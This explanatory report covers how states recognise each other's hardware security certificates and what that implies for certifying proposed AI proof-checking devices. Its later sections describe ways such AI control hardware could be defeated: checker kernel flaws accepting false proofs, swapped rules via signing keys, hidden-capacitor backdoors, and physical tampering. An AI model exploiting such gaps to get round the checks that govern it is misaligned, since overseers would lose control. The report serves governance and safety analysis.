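# Mutual recognition of hardware security certificates between states, and what it implies for AI proof-checking devices

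## What a security certificate states and what it means for another state to recognise it

A security certificate is a public statement that a named version of a product passed a named evaluation. Certified products include encryption modules, firewalls, operating systems and the chips in passports and bank cards. In an evaluation, a laboratory checks the product against written security requirements. A certification body, which is a government agency in most countries and a government-licensed body in others, oversees the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates. Much of this work follows the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). Agencies of twelve countries jointly hold its copyright.

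Manufacturers sell the same chip in many countries and do not want to pay for the same tests in each. Some states have therefore agreed to recognise one another's certificates, which means that each gives the others' certificates the same weight as its own.

A proof-checking device is a proposed kind of hardware that lets an AI system run or act only if a supplied proof shows that it meets a stated safety rule. Such devices would sit in data centres in many countries, and a government would want a reason to trust the units it did not build or test itself. One international authority could certify the devices, a group of states could recognise each other's certificates, or each state could certify the devices for itself. Which of these could work depends first on how much a certificate covers.

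### One chip, from application to publication

On 19 December 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a security controller from the chipmaker Infineon. It is a 16-bit chip for smart cards, with two processors and a unit that encrypts its memory. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) records how the chip was certified.

Infineon applied for the certificate (a vendor or distributor could also have applied) and supplied a security target, a document listing the security properties that the applicant claims for its product. The laboratory tests the product against the requirements in that document, "no more and no less", according to the *FAQ* of India's certification scheme, Common Criteria India. Two firewalls can therefore both be certified even if they were evaluated against quite different lists of functions.

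Protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for one kind of product, narrow that freedom. Buyers who want to compare products can ask for certificates that follow a profile. Infineon's security target follows a profile for security chips from January 2014.

TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, evaluated the chip, reusing some results from the 2024 evaluation for its previous certificate. The laboratory finished on 18 December and gave BSI its evaluation report. BSI then checked that the ratings were comparable with those in other cases, wrote the certification report and issued the certificate the next day. BSI could issue it so soon because it follows every evaluation while it is still running.

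BSI then added the chip to its own list of certified products and notified ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which keeps the public register for the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The register entry (ENISA, 2025) lists the laboratory, the responsible authority, the protection profile and the assurance level, which is "High". Infineon must also publish the certification report on its website.

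All of this helps only a reader who has reason to believe the laboratory and BSI. Accreditation is meant to provide that reason by formally confirming that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. BSI works to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, and laboratories work to a related standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Under the EUCC, the national authority must also notify a laboratory before it may evaluate. Accreditors examine an organisation's staff, procedures and independence, but not the chip, so an accredited laboratory can follow every procedure and still miss a flaw.

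### How deep the laboratory looks

The Common Criteria grade the depth of an examination on a scale of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). A draft revision of the standard (ISO 2024) names the levels and specifies the attack potential that a product must withstand. Attack potential is a combined rating of factors such as the attacker's skill, time, equipment and knowledge of the product.

| Level | Name | Attack potential that the evaluator assumes |
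|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Basic; the evaluator searches only for publicly known weaknesses |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

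At level 2, the evaluator reads the specification of the product's functions and interfaces, the user guidance and a basic description of the architecture. The evaluator also runs independent tests, repeats some of the developer's tests, searches the design documents for weaknesses in the product and tries to break in with modest means. This level should require no more effort from the developer than good commercial practice. The evaluation does not require the source code or the circuit design.

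At level 4 the evaluator also receives a module-by-module description of the design and reads part of the implementation, which for a chip means the description from which the factory makes the circuit. The developer must show that it has controls over its development environment to prevent tampering before the product ships. ISO regards level 4 as the highest level a manufacturer can probably afford for an existing product line.

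Level 6 is the first to require formal mathematics. The developer must write a formal model of the security functions and state their properties in it. Level 7 also requires a formal specification and a formal presentation of the high-level design, and the developer must show formally that the two correspond. The evaluator examines this material, repeats all the developer's tests, and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with high potential could use. ISO notes that level 7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function suited to extensive formal analysis.

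A higher level means somebody checked the manufacturer's claims more thoroughly. It does not mean the claims are stronger, as Common Criteria India also warns, so a product whose manufacturer claims very little could in principle reach level 7. Infineon's chip received level 5 with many additions, including the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, and level 6 for part of its security functions.

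### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate for the Infineon chip covers nine hardware identifiers in one design step, called G12, with two versions of the boot software and listed versions of each optional library. If a card maker loads a different library version, the resulting product is not certified. Some of the firmware on the chip, such as the radio-frequency interface, is not part of the security functions.

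The stated assurance also holds only if the user configures and operates the chip as instructed and keeps it in the kind of environment that the security target assumes. BSI gives no opinion on the strength of the chip's cryptographic algorithms.

The certificate also confirms the chip's resistance only as of the day of issue, and attack methods improve. BSI therefore lets the certificate lapse on 18 December 2030 unless Infineon renews it, and recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, for users who need current results. Infineon must meanwhile watch for vulnerabilities and report them to BSI.

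BSI writes that neither it nor any organisation that recognises the certificate guarantees or endorses the product. In another certificate, BSI (2025) disclaims any warranty, express or implied, on behalf of itself and any such organisation. A foreign state that recognises the certificate takes on no liability if the chip fails.

### Recognition and acceptance

Recognition binds a state to treat a foreign certificate like one of its own, within the limits the agreement sets. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the worldwide agreement, the other signatories recognise the Infineon certificate only up to level 2, plus the procedures for repairing flaws. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) covers another Infineon chip at level 6, but the recognition mark printed on it also stops at level 2. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates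 in the context of the CCRA*, results above level 2 count abroad as level 2 results. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige any foreign authority to rely on the work the laboratory in Essen did beyond that level.

Accepting a product means allowing it for a particular use. This is a separate decision from recognising its certificate, and a different person often makes it. Recognition does not oblige a buyer or regulator to accept the product. For example, even if every EU member state recognises an encryption device's certificate, the device cannot be used to protect EU classified information unless it is on a separate list of products approved for that purpose by the Council, the body in which the member governments meet. *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (Council of the European Union, 2014) is one edition of that list. The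 Council does not publish its refusals, so the list does not show which certified products it turned down, if any.

Likewise, a government could fully recognise a foreign certificate for an AI proof-checking device and still forbid its own data centres to rely on the device.

### The device that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed

The proposal goes back to Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro runs a research organisation called Beneficial AI Research. They argued that tests can reveal problems in an AI system but can never show that there are none, whereas a mathematical proof can, and that no AI, however capable, can prove a false statement. They called the hardware "provably compliant". Step by step it would work like this:

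1. People write a safety rule in a formal language, precise enough for a computer to reason about.
2. An AI system, or its developer, supplies a program together with a proof that running the program will satisfy the rule. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, and George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s.
3. The device checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid the program runs. If it is not, nothing happens.

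The same mechanism can apply to single actions instead of whole programs. A DNA synthesiser or a drone would carry out an instruction only after checking a proof that the instruction complies with the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro compared the scheme to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the decision. They wanted a global industry standard for it, but conceded that some components did not exist yet.

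They called one part of their proposal controversial. They expected that most programs running on such hardware would not be neural networks, since the inside of a language model is too messy to verify. AI would discover the useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, still held to this plan and reported some progress. When people wrote only the specification and AI produced both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

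Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* focuses on actions. It places a proof checker between an AI system, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and the software, machines or networks that the system acts on. The AI attaches a proof to each action it proposes, and the checker allows the action only if the proof is valid. Omohundro expects this to yield trustworthy results even from untrusted AI on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries. If that is right, states would have far fewer devices to certify, because they could certify the proof checkers instead of every AI chip. But the essay adds that the hardware that checks and uses the results must itself be secure, so some certification would still be necessary.

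### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. A blind search for a proof has to go through the possible strings, and their number grows exponentially with length. A proof of forty binary symbols has 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, about a trillion. If the prover can split the problem into two independent halves of twenty symbols, about two million remain, which is one reason why AI that breaks problems down well is good at finding proofs. The checker reads the forty symbols once and confirms that each step is allowed. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

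The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People need to understand the rule and the checker, but they don't need to read the AI's proof.

The gap persisted for a very large proof in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One independent checker went through all of it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release.

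Small checkers can still be wrong. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean FRO, 2026), a release note from the organisation that develops Lean, reports a flaw, repaired in July, in the kernel, the small core that everything else in Lean relies on. A malicious author could have used it to get any statement accepted, true or false. An independent checker lacked this flaw but had an unrelated one, since repaired, and a single crafted proof could have got past both checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such discoveries during the year, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs.

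Lean's developers and users responded with more checkers, 36 at the last count, and with checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. The Riemann proof was checked with several of both kinds. A device with a single checker fixed in its circuit would have none of this redundancy. It could instead carry several checkers from different teams and accept a proof only when they agree, but then there would be more circuitry to evaluate. Repairs would also be awkward, because hardware, as Omohundro points out, costs much more to change than software. Under rules like BSI's, a repaired device is also a changed product, and the certificate covers it only after the holder has applied for maintenance or recertification and the new version has passed.

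### What still rests on trust

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the core of security in their system "rests on the hardware that checks proofs". A proof about a circuit applies to a mathematical model of it, and the real chip can behave differently from the model. In some memory chips, for example, certain patterns of access flip bits that the program never touched. An attacker with physical access can also probe or alter a chip under an electron microscope. Omohundro is reassured by the guards and fences around large data centres. They are weak reassurance between states, because the guards may work for the government that wants to cheat.

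Tegmark and Omohundro propose filling the device with sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and so on, and having it erase its cryptographic keys when it detects an intrusion. They note that an attacker who cannot get in might trigger the erasure to disable the device, and that the sensors must also be trustworthy.

Whether the safety rule is adequate is a separate matter, because a valid proof shows only that the program satisfies the rule as written. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement beforehand, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. No comparable statement exists for "do not harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro accepted this and suggested starting with rules that are easy to write down, such as one that bars anyone without valid credentials from accessing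 a computer. Omohundro thinks that bodies like the US standards agency NIST could write the rules for security and correctness.

The device needs a way to identify the genuine rule and the updates it should accept. Digital signatures can provide this, but whoever holds the signing key can then replace a strict rule with an empty one, and every proof will still pass. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a second layer of rules to govern changes to the first, such as a fixed voting procedure. They also described chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. The issuer could shut down every AI system that depends on these chips by stopping the supply. A large state seems very unlikely to let a rival hold that power.

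They cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. An evaluator who studies only the design files will not see the capacitor. As remedies, they propose protected manufacturing, a record of each chip's path after it leaves the plant, and chips that are easier to inspect. They list the last as an open research problem.

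A certifier of proof-checking devices would then have to vouch that:

- the checker accepts no false proof, in the circuit as well as in the program from which the circuit derives;
- the program or action that goes ahead is the one whose proof the device checked, with no way around the gate;
- the formal rule in the device is the one that the responsible authority adopted, and means what that authority thinks it means;
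- nobody can change the rule or the checker without the agreed signatures, and the right people hold the keys;
- the sensors and the erasure of keys work as specified;
- the chips that leave the factory match the design that the laboratory examined, and the customer receives those chips and no others.

Laboratories already do a good part of the evaluation a proof-checking device would need when they certify smart-card chips under the Common Criteria, which cover design, attack resistance, the development site and delivery. A checker of a few hundred lines of code, unlike a whole AI processor, is close to the narrow kind of product for which assurance level 7 is practical. Certification is least suited to the rule the device enforces, because a laboratory tests a product only against its security target. A device that faithfully enforces a useless rule could therefore earn a valid certificate,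 so somebody other than the laboratory would have to take responsibility for the rule.

There are five main answers to who should certify:

- Many states could recognise each other's certificates to a modest depth, as the signatories of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement do.
- The states of one region could recognise much deeper evaluations among themselves, as BSI and its European counterparts have done for smart cards.
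- One programme could do the work and other countries could borrow its results, as they do with the programme in which the United States and Canada validate cryptographic modules against a US standard, FIPS 140.
- Each state could certify devices for its own territory and owe nothing to anyone else's certificate.
- An international authority could certify the devices, or inspect them, on behalf of all.

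## Recognition among many governments: the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is the widest agreement under which states recognise each other's security certificates. It began on 23 May 2000 with government bodies from 13 countries, and by August 2025 it had 36 participants. In 2014 the members replaced the text, keeping most of its provisions but reducing the depth of evaluation they recognise for most certificates.

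### One evaluation, many markets

The CCRA's founding text, the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), lists four objectives: to hold evaluations to high and consistent standards, widen the choice of evaluated products, end duplicate evaluations, and make the process cheaper and more efficient. Once a product has a Common Criteria certificate, any member should be able to buy or use it without evaluating it again.

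Mutual recognition gives manufacturers access to many markets. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page tells developers that they can reach the global marketplace regardless of where they certify. *CC Embrace Reform Extend*, by the network equipment maker Cisco, called for wider mutual recognition so that vendors would no longer have to pay to certify one product in several regions and could deliver it sooner.

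Governments also benefit, because they can use evaluated products without having their own laboratories. Cyprus joined on these terms in July 2025, so its Digital Security Authority recognises the other members' certificates but does not issue its own.

The founders wrote in the arrangement's preamble that even the most careful criteria cannot cover every eventuality, so evaluators and the bodies that oversee them must use expert judgement. Two competent laboratories could therefore disagree about the same chip, so the members planned to build trust in each other's technical judgement through open debate and a regular exchange of interpretations. Their committees still meet for this purpose, most recently in Tokyo in April 2026 and in Rome that autumn.

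They expected separate agreements between two or more states, rather than the Arrangement, to cover some sensitive government systems. Article 3 also lets a member decline a certificate when the product is meant to protect classified information.

### Authorising and consuming participants

Only government organisations can be participants. An authorising participant sponsors a certification body in its own country, and the other participants recognise the certificates that body issues. A consuming participant recognises certificates but doesn't issue any. The certification body doesn't have to be part of the government. For example, a company called TrustCB operates the Dutch scheme, according to the CCRA list of members.

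Under Article 5, members recognise a certificate from an authorising participant if:

- the laboratory used the Common Criteria and the evaluation method that goes with them, in the versions that the members' Management Committee has endorsed;
- the laboratory has accreditation and a licence from the certification body, or national law has established it and it meets the same licensing requirements;
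- the certification body has accreditation or a basis in national law, and the existing members have accepted it as compliant;
- the certification body monitors the evaluations in progress, and makes sure that laboratories are impartial, apply the criteria correctly and keep confidential information safe.

A state that wants to start issuing certificates must first pass a shadow certification, in which experts from other states follow one of its certifications from the inside. Poland signed as a consuming participant in December 2018, and the members accepted it as an authorising one in February 2023. Ukraine joined in June 2025 and also wants to become an authorising participant. ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute whose staff attended the Tokyo meeting, lists participation in the governing committees as one of the conditions. Other countries would then recognise certificates from Ukraine's national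 authority.

Checks become lighter once a certification body has been admitted. Members should assess each other's bodies at least every five years, but these assessments are voluntary under Article 6 and, under Annex D of the 2014 text, need the consent of the state concerned. This is a weak safeguard against a government that has begun to skew its results, since that government has the most reason to refuse. A refusal would at least alert the other members to a possible problem.

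Helmut Kurth of atsec, which runs evaluation laboratories in several countries, thought the supervision was inadequate even among honest members. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), he argued that the Arrangement was bound to fail because its members had never specified how technically competent a certification scheme or laboratory must be, and had no detailed procedures for overseeing schemes and laboratories to make their results comparable.

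### Votes, vetoes and disagreements

Every participant, including those that issue no certificates, sits on the Management Committee, and each country has one vote. The United States signed in 2000 through two agencies, the standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, but still has only one vote.

All 36 members must agree before a country can join, a new certification body can issue recognised certificates, or the arrangement's text can change. Any one member could therefore block an application from China, for example.

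If two members disagree about a certificate, Article 11 sets out what happens:

1. The members concerned try to settle the matter by negotiation.
2. If they fail, they refer it to the Management Committee, which documents its findings.
3. If that does not settle it either, any member may stop recognising the affected certificates. It only has to notify the committee.

No court or arbitrator decides who was right. The certificate then counts in some member states but not in others, and all of them remain members.

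Under Article 18, the Arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European law, and the members undertake not to try to enforce it in any court. A manufacturer also cannot rely on it if a government ignores a valid certificate. Even the central promise is cautious, with participants saying only that they "plan to recognise" each other's certificates. A member can leave by giving written notice.

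Recognition under the Arrangement is thus a political commitment. Self-interest probably sustains it, since a state that ignores other members' certificates can expect them to ignore its own. This threat matters less to a consuming participant, which issues no certificates.

The arrangement's loose form has made it easy for states to join. It would also let a government stop recognising a rival's certificates for AI proof-checking devices as soon as it became suspicious, and many governments would probably insist on that option. But the manufacturer would have no remedy, nor would any state whose safety plans relied on continued recognition.

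### Why the ceiling fell from level 4 to level 2

Under the 2000 text, members recognised certificates up to level 4 for any kind of product. The 2014 text has two ceilings instead:

- up to level 4, if the laboratory evaluated the product against a collaborative protection profile, and only for the assurance work which that profile prescribes;
- up to level 2 for everything else.

In both cases members also recognise the evaluation of the manufacturer's procedures for repairing flaws.

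A collaborative protection profile is a profile written by an international technical community of government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories. The Management Committee must endorse the community. The profile's supporting documents explain how to test that kind of product, so that laboratories in Canada and Korea do roughly the same work.

The committee agreed on this direction in Paris on 17 September 2012. According to the CCRA Vision Statement, members increasingly wanted shared profiles that several nations could use when buying products and that would support fair competition. Every nation agreed that the new approach would help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results".

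The lower ceiling for all other products was more contentious. Staffan Persson, head of atsec's Swedish laboratory, summarised the argument for it in atsec's *CC and the development of security requirements* (2012). He wrote that the standard did not describe the methods for some assurance requirements in enough detail, so laboratories and schemes could not be relied on to reach the same result. If he was right, a level 4 certificate from one country was not necessarily worth the same as one from another, and members had been promising more than they could justify.

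Any change needed unanimity, so two nations, which the committee did not name, were able to block the limit. Sal La Pietra, atsec's chief executive, complained that speakers at the Paris conference were already presenting the plan as a fact. The committee organised further workshops, and the opponents eventually gave way. The Portal de Administración Electrónica's *Settlement on the recognition of certificates of Common Criteria*, a Spanish government page, records that 26 countries ratified the new text on 8 September 2014. BSI notes that procedures already under way, and updates to older certificates, could still use the level 4 ceiling until September 2017.

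Persson accepted the case for shared profiles but thought the lower ceiling would do damage. The known weakness was in vulnerability analysis, the part of an evaluation in which the laboratory looks for ways to break the product. Members were now handing this problem to separate technical communities. Each would solve it differently, and some might have no expert in it, so buyers could end up with false confidence.

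Persson also expected that members would lose interest in maintaining the higher levels and that skilled evaluators would gradually leave. After some years, there might be nobody left who could write a demanding profile. In a shallow evaluation, evaluators who test a product only from the outside have the same chance of finding a flaw as an attacker does, whereas access to the inside would give them an advantage.

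atsec sells evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in the higher levels. But it was not alone in its concern about vulnerability analysis. Patrick Pailloux, then head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, said at the same conference that this analysis should be at the heart of the work, and regretted that it got lost among the standard's other requirements.

Kurth's 18 months helping to write a joint profile for operating systems show why deeper evaluations are harder to keep comparable. The group agreed fairly easily on the basic security functions, but agreement on how to examine them was "hard to impossible". When someone asked whether the evaluator of an open-source product could look at the source code, which anyone can download, one national scheme first replied, "No, this would destroy comparability of evaluations!" This case is extreme, but if laboratories differ in skill,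 the simplest way to get equal results is to ask less of all of them.

Some of these fears proved more accurate than others. Collaborative profiles were slow to appear. Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Arrangement's website in August 2013, and none was collaborative. Collaborative profiles now exist for network devices, firewalls, disk encryption, databases, biometric systems and printers, among other things.

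The one closest to a proof-checking device covers dedicated security components, the parts of a larger device that guard its keys and other secrets. According to CCRA's *News and Events* page, the group put out a first draft document in December 2016 and published version 1.0 in September 2020. In September 2024 it was still asking for comments on version 2.

The loss of expertise that Persson feared has not happened everywhere. In April and May 2024 alone, France and the Netherlands certified chips from Samsung, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Qualcomm at levels 5 and 6. However, both countries belong to the European agreement on deeper recognition, so some other states recognised their certificates above level 2. This suggests that deep evaluation survives where it has a wider market.

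### A level 5 chip abroad

One of those chips is Qualcomm's Secure Processor Unit SPU280, a security processor built into the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 mobile phone chip. The Dutch scheme certified it on 16 April 2024 at level 5, plus stricter security at the development site and the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis. Suppose Qualcomm presents this certificate to the authority in India, another member.

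The certificate comes from an authorising participant and is current. The CCRA's *Certified Products* list shows it as valid until 16 April 2029. Since June 2019, certificates have gone into an archive after five years unless the holder gets the period extended.

If the product follows a collaborative protection profile, India recognises the work that the profile prescribes, up to level 4. Otherwise, India treats the certificate as equivalent to level 2.

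At level 2, India should then treat the Dutch certificate as equal to an Indian one and not ask for that part of the work to be repeated.

The Dutch laboratory also examined the chip's internal design and attacked the chip as a highly capable attacker would. India may read the public certification report and give this additional work as much credit as it likes, ignore it, or ask for a new evaluation in India.

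The ceiling applies even to products with very simple functions. In September 2023 the Dutch scheme certified the Fort Fox data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, at level 7. Like a proof checker's, its function is narrow enough for a full formal evaluation. Members outside Europe still have to treat the diode's certificate as level 2 unless it follows a collaborative profile.

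Duplicate certification also still occurs. Waterfall, which makes one-way gateways for industrial networks, has two certificates for version 2 of its WF-500. The Netherlands issued one on 24 March 2023 and Singapore issued the other on 16 May. Both are at level 4, with the same three additions. The list does not give the company's reason for getting both, but a plausible one is that, without a collaborative profile, the rules do not require either country to recognize the other's certificate above level 2.

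A manufacturer of proof-checking devices would face the same choice. Other members would have to recognise its certificate only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the device were evaluated against a collaborative profile. Even level 4 assumes an attacker of only enhanced-basic ability, and an intelligence service that wants to defeat a rival's device can do much more than that. The manufacturer could still get a level 6 or 7 certificate, and foreign governments could choose to trust it, but the Arrangement would give them no reason to.

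The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises buyers to consider the vendor's reputation and reliability, and the country of origin, as well as the certificate.

### Members, rivals and absentees

The members divide evenly. CCRA's *Common Criteria* page lists these:

| Region | Authorising participants (18) | Consuming participants (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
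| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea | Bangladesh, Indonesia, New Zealand, Pakistan |
| Middle East and Africa | Qatar, Turkey | Ethiopia, Israel, Jordan |
| North America | Canada, United States | None |

There may be more members by now. ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* (2026), from the programme of the members' annual conference, lists a signing in Rome on 29 September 2026 for new member countries.

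India and Pakistan both signed the arrangement in 2014, as did Greece and Turkey, so political rivalry does not keep states from joining the same arrangement. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) reports that India will chair the arrangement's development board, which maintains the standard, until April 2028.

The Arrangement has not yet shown that two rivals can both issue certificates for important hardware and trust each other's. Pakistan and Greece issue no certificates, so India and Turkey have never had to rely on their rivals' laboratories. Pakistan does have to recognise Indian certificates, but only up to a modest depth of evaluation and with an exception for classified information, and it faces no legal penalty for refusing.

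China and Russia are not members. An agreement on AI hardware without China would cover only part of the problem, and China could join the Arrangement only with the consent of every member, including the United States and India.

Membership grew between January 2019 and August 2025 because the number of consuming participants rose from 12 to 18. The number of states that issue certificates was 18 at both dates. Poland and Qatar began to issue them during that period, and two founding members stopped.

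The first was the United Kingdom, in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that good security depends on product development, system design, awareness of threats and a quick response to them. It said that evaluating individual products could contribute but mattered less and less, and that British developers and buyers showed little demand for certificates. It concluded that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. The country still recognises other members' certificates, and promised to keep helping with collaborative profiles for technologies that interest it.

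New Zealand had shared a certification authority with Australia, which has continued alone since New Zealand gave up its authorising status in October 2021. The only reason given in the announcement was that the change better reflected New Zealand's level of effort.

Neither government complained about foreign laboratories or about the Arrangement. The Arrangement had made it easy to stop, because a state that closes its scheme can still use everyone else's certificates and keeps its vote. The members that still run schemes and the manufacturers that pay for evaluations bear the cost. This division of labour may be sensible for firewalls, but for proof-checking devices it would leave many governments dependent on a few foreign authorities for their assurance, with no evaluators of their own who could tell when something was wrong.

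The European part of the table is also changing. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the EU's national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, because the EU-wide scheme has replaced them.

### Labels for connected devices

States can also cooperate on much more modest projects, such as the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, which deals with connected devices (the "Internet of Things"). The European Commission took part in the initiative's fifth conference on 4 November 2026. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists the Commission alongside eleven countries: Germany, Finland, Hungary, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Brunei and the United Arab Emirates.

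The members want to raise the baseline security of these devices, protect consumers and reduce manufacturers' compliance costs. They intend to set up a forum for cooperation between governments. Their work is meant to respect each member's national powers and laws, and the Commission does not mention any duty to recognise another country's label in its announcement.

Nine of the eleven countries also belong to the Recognition Arrangement, so the initiative mostly brings together governments that already cooperate. The other two are Brunei and the United Arab Emirates. The United Kingdom, one of the nine, stopped certifying individual products under the Common Criteria but evidently still sees a use for simple requirements that apply to a whole market. The United States, India and China are not part of the initiative.

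Baseline requirements suit products like cheap cameras, where the usual problem is that the manufacturer ignored security, and a wrongly awarded label does limited harm. A proof-checking device has to withstand a determined attacker, possibly the government of the country where it is installed. The labelling initiative could at most help with the ordinary equipment around the device.

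## Deeper recognition within Europe: the SOG-IS agreement and the EUCC

The worldwide Arrangement obliges its members to recognise most certificates only up to level 2. A smaller group of European states recognise each other's certificates up to level 7 for smartcard chips and some other hardware. They began under an agreement called SOG-IS, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, the European Commission group that approved its first text. The EUCC has been replacing it since 27 February 2025.

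Much of the work at level 2 can follow written instructions, but from level 5 upwards the verdict depends on which attacks the laboratory knows and how well its staff carry them out. A laboratory's report that no attack worked is worth little if it never tried the attack that matters. The argument for keeping deep recognition within a small group of states is therefore that a state can rely on a foreign verdict only if the foreign laboratory uses the same attack methods and has the skill to apply them, and if both states share a law that can correct bad work. The European record supports the need for shared methods and skills better than the need for shared law.

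### From the 1995 recommendation to the 2010 agreement

In April 1995 the Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation that led SOG-IS to approve a recognition agreement on 26 November 1997, more than two years before the worldwide Arrangement began. The second version, the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (SOG-IS, 1999), aimed to spare products a second evaluation abroad, as the later Arrangement did. Its article on scope set no upper limit on the evaluation level. A country could have more than one certification body, and two thirds of the management committee could expel a member for serious or persistent breaches.

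The third version of SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) is more cautious. It names agencies from France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway. They recognise each other's certificates up to level 4 for products in general. Above that level, they recognise certificates only in technical domains (kinds of product with agreed evaluation methods), and only from certification bodies that have proved extra competence in the domain. Each country may have only one certification body, which must not be purely commercial.

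To issue certificates that count above level 4, a certification body has to go through a second admission procedure:

1. It must have had recognition up to level 4 for more than a year and have issued at least three recognised certificates.
2. Experts from at least two other states normally follow its certifications in the new domain, as they did when it first joined.
3. The management committee may pick products and ask the applicant to analyse their weaknesses using the members' shared attack methods.
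4. The committee may also send experts to the laboratories to question the staff and look at the premises.
5. The experts report within a month of finishing. The committee then rejects the application or accepts it, possibly with a limit on the level or the domain.

The third step goes beyond ordinary accreditation because it lets other states find out whether the applicant can break a chip they have chosen.

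Few countries have qualified to issue recognised certificates at the higher levels. In 2010 the French, German, British and Dutch certification bodies could do so for smartcards, and Spain had applied. A later list, in the French agency ANSSI's *International Agreements*, has ten signatories, now including Austria and Italy. Only the earlier four and Spain could issue recognised smartcard certificates at the higher levels, and the other five signatories relied on them.

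The agreement had little legal force. As under the worldwide Arrangement, a member could stop recognising a disputed certificate if negotiation failed, and could make an exception for classified information. Deep recognition therefore worked for years without a binding law, although all the members were close partners and most were in the EU.

### Chips and security boxes

The 2010 agreement began with one technical domain, "smart cards and similar devices", and the members later added "hardware devices with security boxes". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, which created the EUCC, kept both domains.

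| Technical domain | What provides much of the security | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smart cards and similar devices | Specialised hardware elements, often separable from the rest | Smartcard chips, cards with their software, Trusted Platform Modules (security chips in computers), tachograph cards |
| Hardware devices with security boxes | A physical enclosure designed to resist direct attack | Payment terminals, smart meters, vehicle tachographs, hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys |

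SOG-IS explained why smartcards needed methods of their own. An attacker can often get hold of one or more of the devices and take as long as necessary. The device may contain keys and has to protect itself, for example by detecting tampering. Different companies often make the chip, its operating system and the application, and production can be spread over many sites. SOG-IS contrasted smartcards in these respects with the general-purpose hardware in a PC.

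A proof-checking device fits this description well, because the government of the country where it is installed could have physical possession of it for years. An ordinary AI processor does not fit, which is another reason to put the checker in a small separate component and leave the processor outside the certificate.

A product does not qualify for a domain just because its function is simple. For example, the other SOG-IS members had to recognise the Fort Fox data diode's level 7 certificate only up to level 4, unless the diode counted as a device with a security box.

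ANSSI states that the other signatories recognise French certificates up to level 7 in both domains. The smartcard documents attached to the 2010 agreement support evaluations up to the same level. Most of these documents were mandatory, including one on attack methods and one on how to rate an attack.

The rating document matters because few chips resist every attack. Suppose two specialists at a laboratory work for six weeks with a laser and extract a key from a chip. The chip can still pass if the attack is harder than any it is certified to resist. Without the document, one laboratory might count the laser as exotic equipment and pass the chip, while another might count it as standard and fail it. With it, both use the same rules to score time, skill, equipment and knowledge for this kind of product, so they should arrive at the same rating.

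This makes results comparable but not necessarily correct, because laboratories that work from one list of attacks can all miss an attack that is not on it. Researchers have found serious flaws in certified smartcard chips.

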